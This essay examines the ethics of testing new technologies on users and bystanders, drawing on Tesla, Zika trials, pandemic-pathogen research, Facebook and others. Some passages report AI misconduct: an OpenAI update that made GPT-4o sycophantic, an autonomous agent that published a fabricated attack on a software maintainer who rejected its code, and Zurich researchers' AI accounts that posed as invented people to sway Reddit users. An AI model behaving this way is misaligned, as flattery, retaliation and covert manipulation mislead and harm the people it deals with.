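Many companies would say they do consult the public, because they try a product on some users before releasing it to everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered them, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

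OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour had generally looked good. Some employees who specialise in how the model should behave talked to it and felt that something was slightly off, but their main concern was its tone, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, compared their reactions with those of people who had the old version, and found that they seemed to like it. The company put these users' approval ahead of its testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

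The users' approval was weak evidence partly because OpenAI had also used approval to train the model. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and for this update OpenAI added those clicks to the signals that rewarded the model during training. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also measured such clicks in the trial, and it took the users' approval as a reason to release the model.

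An average score would also miss a rare harm. Around that time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI post copied on Longterm Wiki. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users would probably include nobody who was harmed, but a release to everyone would harm about 5,000 people. A satisfied user can also give a thumbs-up to advice that hurts somebody else. For example, a man may be pleased with a conversation in which a chatbot encourages him to send his sister a furious message, but his sister can't rate that conversation.

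OpenAI chose to release the update and didn't announce it in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. Only OpenAI could withdraw it. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This was much faster than a car recall. OpenAI argues that no set of tests will catch every problem and that real use reveals some of them. It also promised to let worries about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, to announce changes more openly, and in some cases to try new versions first on users who volunteer.

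### Enthusiasts run the trial

Uber paid and trained the people who supervised its test cars. Tesla has asked customers who bought its software to do a similar job. It sells two driver-assistance systems that are easy to confuse. Autopilot, introduced in 2015, steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving also attempts to drive on city streets. Tesla released a test version of Full Self-Driving to selected customers in October 2020, warning them that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time. By the end of 2022, any North American customer who had bought the software could ask to join the test. These drivers had agreed to supervise an unfinished product, but the cyclists and pedestrians around them had received no warning and could not refuse.

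Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2022 that a company that believes its automation will reduce deaths has a moral duty to deploy it, even if people then sue. If the belief were correct, bystanders would benefit too. But under this argument the company decides when the evidence is good enough, and the most optimistic of 20 groups would also sincerely believe that its technology saves lives.

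The best-known court case over a bystander's death concerns Autopilot and a crash that happened before customers had the test version of Full Self-Driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee had Autopilot on and was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped when he drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked vehicle and two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

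McGee was an ordinary customer using a feature that Tesla had released, but the victims' lawyers argued that this was still an experiment on the public. Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. One of the lawyers said that choice "turned our roads into test tracks", according to Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict*. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, as Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash* reports. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. McGee had already settled with the victims.

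Tesla says that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. It also says that no car from 2019 or 2025 would have prevented the crash, and that the verdict will delay technology that saves lives. These are serious points, and the jury accepted that most of the blame was McGee's. But Tesla could have kept Autopilot from working on any road like that one, whereas McGee could have prevented only this crash, by watching the road. Tesla also controlled much of the evidence. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that a forensic expert hired by the victims' side recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having.

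The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still undecided that autumn. Tesla argues that the recklessness of the driver, McGee, caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides' estate and Angulo reply that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about how safe it was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

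Other groups have joined the case because it could affect new products in general. The US Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the court that such verdicts could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers who represent injured people answered that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). If the lawyers are right, bystanders have some indirect influence over a developer, because it must allow for what a jury might award them. But six years passed before a jury heard this case, and Tesla kept selling its software in the meantime.

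An enthusiast can run a trial without a large company. In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two weather balloons from Baja California in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. In the upper atmosphere this gas forms particles that reflect sunlight, and some scientists think spraying millions of tonnes of it could cool the planet, with uncertain effects on rainfall and the ozone layer. Iseman had not asked the Mexican government for permission or told people living nearby. The balloons carried no instruments, so he could not tell whether they had burst at the right height. He and Andrew Song then founded a company, Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" to fund further launches.

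A few grams of sulphur dioxide could not measurably change the weather or hurt anyone on the ground. Critics worried more about the precedent, since the same reasoning would support much larger releases. Iseman told *MIT Technology Review*, which revealed the launches in December 2022, that with the climate warming it would be morally wrong not to do this. The following month Mexico's environment ministry said it would prohibit such experiments, partly because nobody had notified the government and local communities or obtained their consent. Within weeks Make Sunsets was launching balloons from Nevada instead. Mexico could prohibit launches from its own territory, but if the launches ever grew large enough to change the climate, Mexicans would feel the effects wherever the balloons took off.

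In February 2026 an enthusiast's trial of an AI agent harmed Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He and his colleagues had been receiving a flood of poor code written with AI, so they required a human who understood the changes to take part in any contribution. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to make the program faster. Willison (2026), another software developer, notes that the agent was answering a request labelled as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the change, as the rule required.

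The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh. It had searched the web for his past work and personal details, and its post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". In his account, included in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact. He could laugh off the insults, but he worried that a future employer's software might find the post and treat it as true, and that someone with a secret would be an easier target.

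The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act on a computer and online with little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later and described the project as a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The term fits, since nobody knew what such agents would do once people released them on the internet. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a later post on Shambaugh's site, The Shamblog, quotes the operator's explanation at length. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, and write a blog about its work. When the agent mentioned that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

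The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. The instructions they published contain no order to harm anyone. They describe the agent as a "scientific programming God" and include orders not to back down when it is right and not to be an "asshole". Nobody can check this account, because the operator is anonymous and has not released full records. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a human wrote it while posing as an AI at 5 per cent.

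Even by their own description, the operator had thought about risk mainly as it affected themselves. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine so that it could not leak their personal data, and switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The maintainers could reject the agent's code but could not switch it off, and Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to do so. After learning about the attack, the operator told the agent that it "should act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The agent's account became inactive only after Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut it down.

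## What does research ethics owe to bystanders?

Neither Tesla nor the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun needed an ethics committee's approval before starting. Medical researchers usually do, and they have had written rules about experiments on people since the 1940s. Those rules could be a model for developers in other fields, but they contain very little about bystanders. They were mostly a response to abuses of the people being experimented on.

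### Rules written for the person in the study

American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947, in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first principle requires the subject's voluntary consent. It also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the physicians take part themselves. Palacios and Shah (2019), in *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, explain that this exception spared Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba, in which members of the research team took part and one died. They don't see why a scientist's willingness to risk her own life should justify exposing other people, especially as she may overrate her research. The same objection applies to an engineer who rides in her own test car.

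The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the current version of a declaration that doctors' associations from many countries adopted in 1964. It sets out principles for medical research on human participants. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), under a new passage, researchers should "carefully consider how the benefits, risks, and burdens of research are distributed". That wording could cover risks to bystanders, but the Declaration sets no limit on those risks.

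In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 supplied the principles behind the federal rules. It came from a commission that Congress set up after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The men also infected people who were not in the study. From 1975 the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting people in research. The Belmont Report mentions that research can affect subjects' families and society at large, but it gives special weight to the subject.

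The Common Rule, the main set of US federal regulations on research with human subjects, applies to research that the government conducts or funds. It therefore does not cover most tests that companies run at their own expense, whether on public roads or on their own users. Under the rule, an institutional review board, a committee that examines each study before it starts, must check that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects. The board must also judge these risks reasonable given any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. A subject is, roughly, a living person whom the researchers study by dealing with her directly or using private information that identifies her. A neighbour who catches an infection from a volunteer in a vaccine trial is not a subject, because the researchers are not studying her.

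Under one clause, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as a risk. SACHRP illustrates the limits of this exclusion with a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders. A board should consider whether publishing the results would stigmatise these families, but not whether politicians might later use the results to put such families under surveillance. The clause doesn't exclude the neighbour's infection, which is a direct effect of the trial, but the criteria for approving a study don't mention her. Researchers must report unexpected problems involving risks to "subjects or others", but by then the others may already have been harmed.

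The clause also makes the comparison of risks and benefits lopsided, because a board can't count the harm that knowledge from a study may later cause. It can still count the importance of that knowledge in the study's favour, even though knowledge is important largely because of what people may later do with it.

In 2022 the US Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) recommended that ethics review boards consider direct risks to people outside a study when these exceed the ordinary risks of daily life. It wanted to keep this duty limited, partly because researchers already complain that boards take on too much, and it said boards could rely on specialist committees for matters such as radiation. The recommendation is not binding, though many boards consider such risks voluntarily. Steel (2026) notes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that US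 regulations still set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and do not require their consent.

### The Zika panel

The gap became a practical problem in 2016, a year after the Zika virus began to spread widely in Brazil. Most adults who catch Zika have mild symptoms or none, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage the fetus's brain. Researchers proposed a human challenge trial, in which they would deliberately infect healthy volunteers in the United States to learn about the disease and test vaccines quickly. The volunteers would stay in a clinic for about two weeks.

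The two possible funders of a Zika challenge trial, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, asked an independent panel whether the trial could be ethical. In February 2017, the panel's nine members published *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017). They thought such a trial could be justified in principle, but advised against one at the time.

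The known risks to volunteers were not the main obstacle. Zika can trigger Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and may cause paralysis. The panel put the chance of developing the syndrome at 1.1 to 2.3 in 10,000 infections. It judged the known risks roughly comparable to those healthy volunteers face in early drug trials, though much about Zika was still uncertain. Researchers could also explain the danger to volunteers, monitor them and treat them early.

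The risk to other people was harder to control. A volunteer could infect a sexual partner, who might be pregnant, or a mosquito could carry the virus from a volunteer to a stranger. Among more than 400 infected pregnant women in the United States and its territories, 6 per cent had a fetus or infant with birth defects. The figure was 11 per cent among those infected in the first three months of pregnancy. A Brazilian study found abnormalities in 42 per cent of cases.

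Nobody knew how long a volunteer would remain infectious. Tests had detected the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection and its genetic material about six months after symptoms, but a positive test does not prove that a man can still infect anyone. In one case, a woman caught the virus from her partner between 34 and 41 days after his infection, so two weeks in a clinic would not have prevented it.

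The panel gave several reasons why outsiders need especially strong protection. Researchers may not know who the outsiders are, and the outsiders may not know they have been put at risk. Some are children, who can't protect their own interests. Infecting people who had not agreed could also damage public trust in vaccine research, which needs large numbers of volunteers. The panel concluded that "risks to them are only reasonable if they can be reduced to near-zero".

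The panel supported this standard by comparing a Zika trial with other challenge trials. Researchers who infect volunteers with malaria or dengue can isolate them until they test negative. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* notes that some malaria trials have also taken place in cities without the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The panel reasoned that if those trials could almost eliminate the risk to outsiders, a Zika trial should too. But it didn't say what probability counts as near zero, and the comparison is better evidence of how far researchers can reduce the risk than of how far they are obliged to reduce it.

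Reducing the risk would also have burdened the volunteers. The panel considered long isolation, but most challenge trials keep people in for no more than ten days, and a longer stay might put volunteers off. It also considered enrolling only women. Although the greatest danger is to a fetus, researchers could screen a woman for pregnancy, provide contraception and ask for her consent. If they infected a man, his partner would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Even with only women enrolled, the researchers would depend on volunteers being honest about their sex lives.

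The panel's other main objection was that the trial might not be needed. Several Zika vaccines were already in testing, and it wasn't clear that companies would change their plans because of a challenge trial. The trial's risks are harder to defend if a vaccine would arrive just as soon without it.

Anna Durbin, a vaccine researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought the panel had exaggerated the danger. In IRB Advisor's *Researcher: Human Infection Trials for Zika Could Be Safely Performed*, she pointed out that more than 40,000 travellers' cases had led to only about 40 cases of sexual transmission, or roughly one in 1,000. If 20 volunteers each had that chance of infecting a partner, the chance of at least one infection would be about 2 per cent, and a fetus would be at risk only if the partner was pregnant or became so soon afterwards. These figures probably miss some infections, since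 most people with Zika have no symptoms and may never be tested. They still suggest that a small trial with good contraception would have been unlikely to harm a fetus. The panel did not put a number on "near zero", so it is unclear whether the risk would have been low enough to meet that standard.

Both of the panel's objections soon weakened. Palacios and Shah report that by 2019 scientists thought people with Zika could usually infect others for about 30 days, much less than the six months feared earlier. The epidemic had also faded, leaving too few natural infections to test a vaccine in the field, which made a challenge trial more valuable. Palacios and Shah, who had both served on the panel, now thought such a trial could be worthwhile if it had independent review and a plan to protect bystanders. Johns Hopkins later gained approval for a Zika challenge trial and began recruiting. *Fourth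 Controlled Human Infection Model (CHIM) meeting* reports that when specialists discussed a Zika protocol in 2023, one concern was how to explain why only women could enrol.

In practice, the near-zero standard delayed the research until scientists knew more. A delay like this is easier to accept when the missing knowledge can come from elsewhere, as it did here from patients who had caught Zika naturally. But with a new technology, the only way to learn about a risk may be to expose somebody to it.

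### Who should check

The Zika panel existed only because two funders were worried enough to create it. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), eight of its nine members proposed a more regular arrangement for trials with contentious risks whose benefit to society depended heavily on circumstances. A small group of reviewers, chosen for each case from a national database, would judge whether the trial was worth doing and what precautions it needed. They would publish their opinion, according to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*. Outsiders could then see why the reviewers had judged a risk to them acceptable, even if they had no part in the decision.

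The bioethicist Nir Eyal and colleagues suggested a broader but lighter procedure the same year. In a pilot lasting a few years, funders such as the US National Institutes of Health would give every applicant a standard questionnaire. Applicants would have to estimate the risk to people outside their study and justify any they foresaw. Online advice would help them work out who legally counted as a participant.

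The two proposals would catch different mistakes. A special panel can examine one trial closely, but somebody must first notice that the trial needs it. A questionnaire would cover every trial and help regulators learn how common such risks are, but researchers would be estimating the danger of their own work, which they have reasons to want approved. A funder could use the questionnaire to decide which trials to send to a panel.

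### A volunteer and her neighbour

Philosophers disagree about whether bystanders should have the same protection as volunteers. Suppose researchers are testing a live vaccine, made from a weakened virus. A volunteer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous infection, and a neighbour who shares a lift with her every morning has the same chance of catching such an infection from her. The researchers must ask the volunteer for her consent, and the question is whether they must also ask the neighbour.

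Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers often don't need bystanders' consent, because they use volunteers as a means of doing the research but don't use bystanders at all. They would lose data if a volunteer dropped out, but the trial would work just as well if a neighbour moved away. The risk to the neighbour is a side effect, and Walen thinks people have a weaker claim to veto a side effect than to veto being used.

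Researchers can replace a volunteer who refuses to take part. But if everyone who shared a lift, a bus or a bed with a volunteer could refuse, a single objection could stop the trial and prevent a vaccine that many others need.

Helen Frowe draws a similar line in *Bystanders, risks, and consent* (2020) and uses it to criticise the near-zero standard. She argues that the permissible risk to bystanders should rise with the good a trial is likely to do. A 1 in 10,000 chance of serious illness might be too much to impose on the neighbour if the vaccine would prevent only a mild rash, but it might be acceptable without her agreement if the vaccine would stop an epidemic. Frowe also asks whether it matters that a bystander might benefit from the research herself. The neighbour might be more easily persuaded to accept the risk if she could catch the disease the vaccine prevents.

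Others deny that the line between subjects and bystanders justifies weaker protection for bystanders. Barker and Polcrack made this case about transplanting animal organs into people, which could introduce a new virus into the human population. Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson made it about experiments that create dangerous new viruses. They all reason that research can harm both groups. An infected neighbour would be just as ill as an infected volunteer, even if the researchers learned nothing from her illness. Walen replies that equal danger does not by itself show that both need to consent, because using someone is different from affecting her.

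The strongest comparison for the neighbour may be with research subjects who have not consented. American rules allow some research on such people, but usually require that the risk to them be minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of everyday life. Steel cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds the lack of similar protection for bystanders hard to reconcile with their equal moral worth. If the researchers had enrolled the volunteer without asking her, they would usually have had to keep her risk minimal, but no federal limit protects the neighbour, who hasn't been asked either.

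Walen's distinction could explain why the volunteer can veto her own part in the trial, but it doesn't show how much risk the researchers may impose on the neighbour. The neighbour can't protect herself by refusing, which is some reason to set her limit lower than the risk the volunteer may accept. The Zika panel reasoned in a similar way, and this reasoning is compatible with the view that the neighbour's consent isn't required. Frowe challenges the panel more directly, because she thinks a large enough benefit can raise the limit well above zero.

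In *Risky research and bystander consent*, Hanser (2020) thinks it's easy to imagine cases in which researchers would need a bystander's consent, and that the need partly depends on how the research endangers her. Researchers would endanger the neighbour directly if they released infected mosquitoes under her window, whereas if the volunteer broke a promise to stay at home and infected her in the lift, the danger would reach her through somebody else's choice. Even if the risk were 1 in 10,000 either way, her claim to be asked first seems stronger in the case of the mosquitoes.

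Even if the volunteer and the neighbour are equally likely to be infected, the neighbour may be harmed more. Researchers can screen the volunteer for conditions that would make an infection worse, watch her for symptoms and treat her at once. The neighbour may be pregnant or have a weak immune system, and she may not think to mention the trial to her doctor. The trial may also put many neighbours at risk. If 50,000 people each faced a 1 in 10,000 risk, it would infect five of them on average.

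### Whether a community can consent

Researchers could hardly get the agreement of 50,000 people one by one, so some ethicists have suggested asking the community as a whole. Carolyn Neuhaus defends this approach for field trials that release genetically modified animals, arguing that it would give people authority over what happens in their own backyards and on their children's playgrounds.

Steel agrees that a community should be able to decide such things, but he thinks it usually already has. In a democracy, people can vote and campaign for stricter rules on research, and the resulting laws bind everyone, so a researcher who obeys them has the community's permission. Public meetings and advisory boards can still improve a study and may make the permission more democratic, but researchers usually don't need them to get permission.

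One objection is that democracies often neglect minorities, and Tuskegee shows how badly. Steel accepts that a government can lose the right to give permission on a group's behalf by treating that group badly enough. But he wants to keep such exceptions narrow, because every country has marginalised groups. If marginalisation always cancelled a government's authority over research, it would also cancel its authority over food safety, traffic and taxes.

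It can also be hard to say which community should decide. Steel's example is a French trial in which gay men took an antibiotic after sex to prevent infections. The trial could affect other gay men by changing sexual habits and the spread of disease. But resistant bacteria could reach anyone sexually active, so there was no clear reason to consult only gay men.

Steel compares a group that no government can speak for to an unconscious patient with no family. Doctors treat such a patient in an emergency if almost anyone would want the treatment, but wait for her to wake up if the choice depends on her values and the delay is safe. Researchers could likewise test reflective roof coatings that keep homes cool, because few people object to relief from dangerous heat. Researchers who were unsure whether a fair vote would approve their study would have a strong reason not to go ahead.

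The weak point in this argument is that American research rules set no limit on the risk to bystanders, and few voters know that. A community that had debated the risk and set a limit would have given permission in a meaningful sense. The same problem arises outside medicine, as in Arizona, where the elected governor had allowed Uber's tests. By Steel's reasoning, the people of Tempe had arguably given permission through him, although the state had never examined what they were permitting. Steel would let governments require researchers to consult communities directly, and thinks this could be an excellent idea where democratic oversight is weak.

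Asking local leaders is not an obvious alternative to asking each person. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* examined views in a Yoruba community in Nigeria on research that stores people's tissue samples. Most of the researchers, three of the four elders and 60 per cent of the focus group participants thought individuals should decide for themselves, whatever their ruler had approved. However, these were people who might take part and could therefore refuse, which bystanders often can't do.

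Another option is to ask the public how much risk is acceptable before anyone proposes a particular trial. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* suggests that community engagement could help set the risk limit for challenge trials, though public opinion alone would not settle it. People would then have some influence over the risk even if nobody could ask each of them about every study.

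### Research on potential pandemic pathogens

The risk to bystanders is largest in research that may have no human subjects. In 2011 it emerged that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets. The scientists wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. But a virus that spreads between ferrets might also spread between people, and one infected laboratory worker could carry it outside.

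An ethics board that protects human subjects does not review experiments on ferrets. Even if the Common Rule had applied, the board would have had to disregard the chance of someone using the published mutations to make a weapon. At American institutions that do this kind of work, biosafety committees instead consider the danger to workers, the public and the environment. Each institution sets up its own committee, but federal guidelines require at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community.

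Estimates of the danger differ enormously. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory accidents to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Allowing for how many people a pandemic might kill, they calculated an expected toll of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year of work. Fouchier answered that his laboratory had much stronger precautions, and put its risk at less than one such event in 33 billion years.

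A tiny risk to each person can mean thousands of expected deaths, as with the limit attributed to Arthur Compton. The critics' lower figure of 2,000 deaths a year, spread over the 7.2 billion people then alive, is an annual risk of about one in 3.6 million per person. A board that looked only at the risk per person might well call it near zero, but no ethics committee would knowingly approve a trial expected to kill 2,000 people who weren't taking part in it.

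The researchers do not use any of these people as a means, so Walen's argument would not automatically give them a veto. Under Frowe's, the benefit would still have to be large enough to justify the danger, and whether it is depends on whose estimate is right. Steel's answer has a different difficulty, because a pandemic would cross borders. Dutch and American voters can ask their governments to restrict this research, but people in Indonesia have no vote on what a laboratory in Rotterdam or Wisconsin does.

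## What is owed to users who do not know they are part of a test?

An unaware user is the person being tested, unlike the neighbour in the vaccine trial, who is a bystander and adds nothing to its results. If a company gives half its customers a new version of an app to see whether they spend longer on it, it needs those customers' reactions. It can also ask them first by putting a question on their screens, whereas Uber could not have found everyone who might cross its cars' path.

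The usual case for informed consent applies to users who don't know they are being tested, yet companies seldom ask for their consent. Many companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly give people one of two versions of a product and compare how the two groups behave. On social media, people rarely know they are in these tests, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*.

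### Facebook's emotion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the selection of friends' posts shown to 689,003 people. There were too many posts for the site's News Feed to show them all, so software picked about 300 out of 1,500. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe using this filter to test whether emotions spread online. Some people saw fewer posts with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. Each time a person loaded the feed, each emotional post had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being left out, though it stayed on the friend's own page. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

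Software then counted the emotional words in the three million posts these people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per 1,000 than their control group. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of a similar size. The average participant wrote fewer than 200 words that week, so the drop in positive words comes to roughly one for every five people. However, word counts are a crude measure of mood, and a few people could have been affected more than this small average suggests. The only selection requirement Kramer and colleagues mention is using Facebook in English, which would not have kept out people with depression.

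Kramer worked for Facebook, but his two co-authors were at Cornell University when they designed the experiment. Cornell's review board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After an outcry, Verma, the editor of the journal that published the study, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop the academics from using Facebook's data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of consent and letting people opt out. So academics helped plan an experiment on nearly 700,000 people, and no ethics board examined whether those people should have had a choice.

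Even when a board reviews a test on a platform, it may not require consent. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* used Meta's advertising system to compare messages encouraging people in six countries to get vaccinated against Covid-19. A board at the University of Texas at Austin allowed the study without consent because Meta handled all contact with the public and gave the researchers only totals. This arrangement protected people's privacy, but it would not have protected them from a harmful message.

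Another way to avoid the rules is to call a test a service improvement. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that hospitals may treat evaluating a minor change in care as quality improvement instead of research. A company can describe almost any product test the same way.

### What accepting the terms establishes

Kramer and colleagues wrote that everyone who opens a Facebook account agrees to its Data Use Policy, and that this constituted informed consent to the study. The claim is doubtful even as a matter of law. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) reports that experts disagreed about whether a clause on research to improve the site covered an experiment like this one. Kashmir Hill, a journalist at *Forbes*, found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy only in May 2012, four months after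 the experiment.

Clearer wording would have helped Facebook's legal position more than its moral one. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Puschmann and Bozdag quote, argues that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, a warning of foreseeable risks, someone to contact with questions, and a way to opt out without penalty. A user who had read every line of Facebook's policy would not have known that the company was about to hide her friends' happier posts. If she objected to experiments in general, she could only leave Facebook and lose touch with people there. And few users read such documents at all, as Kane (2026) points out in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*

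Terms of service can establish that a user agreed to a product the company will keep changing, which is a reason not to require a new agreement whenever the company moves a button. But they are weak evidence that users accepted this particular use of the News Feed. Research that Puschmann and Bozdag cite found that most users did not know how Facebook filtered their friends' posts, or that it filtered them at all.

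### Koko's AI-assisted messages

Koko, an American non-profit, runs an online service where people struggling with their mental health exchange supportive messages with strangers. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had tried using GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI, to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. The model drafted a reply, which a human helper could edit before sending. Recipients rated these messages higher than those people had written alone, and replies took half as long. But Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he explained, and Koko withdrew the feature.

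Many readers concluded that Koko had secretly experimented on vulnerable people. Morris replied that his first post had been badly worded, that the feature was opt-in, and that everyone knew about it during the few days it ran. He also said the test would be exempt from informed consent rules. The helpers evidently chose to use the drafts. What the recipients understood is less clear, because Morris's first account describes people who liked the messages before learning where they came from. Koko did not publish a study that would settle this.

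### The Zurich study on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went to an ethics committee about their study. To test whether AI could change people's minds in a real debate, they chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the team checked AI-written replies and then posted them from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments.

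The forum banned bots and required people to disclose AI-written text. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* describes how the Zurich accounts also used invented personal histories. One posed as a survivor of sexual assault, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used a second AI model to guess the other person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their comments had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

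The ethics committee warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators also said that the team switched from the general arguments in its approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

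After they finished posting, the researchers told the moderators about the study, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. In an email that eWeek quotes, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. They argued that their study was low-risk and would help forums defend against people who use the same methods maliciously.

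### Is an untested launch any better?

The best defence of A/B tests is that a company that doesn't run them still has to choose what to do to its users, and will know less about the consequences. Suppose Facebook had suspected that gloomy posts drove people away and had hidden those posts from everyone. Nobody would have consented to that either, and Facebook might never have found out whether it affected anyone's mood.

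*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example. Pearson, an education company, faced criticism for randomly adding encouraging messages to some students' software without telling them. Students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts and encouraged everyone, few people would have complained, but the software would have been worse.

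Meyer and colleagues suspected that people often object to an experiment even when they would have accepted either of the things it compares. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from hospital safety to driverless cars. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections. Each participant read about only one decision, in which the director had the checklist printed on every doctor's badge, put it up on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one of these two methods to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. Healthcare workers showed a similar pattern.

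None of the descriptions said whether the director would ask for consent. Yet in the four studies where the researchers sorted participants' comments, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had been asked or told, compared with under 1 per cent of those who read about a single policy. Meyer and colleagues consider this inconsistent, since patients face the same untested methods either way. They warn that such objections could lead decision-makers to introduce methods without testing them, or to test them in secret.

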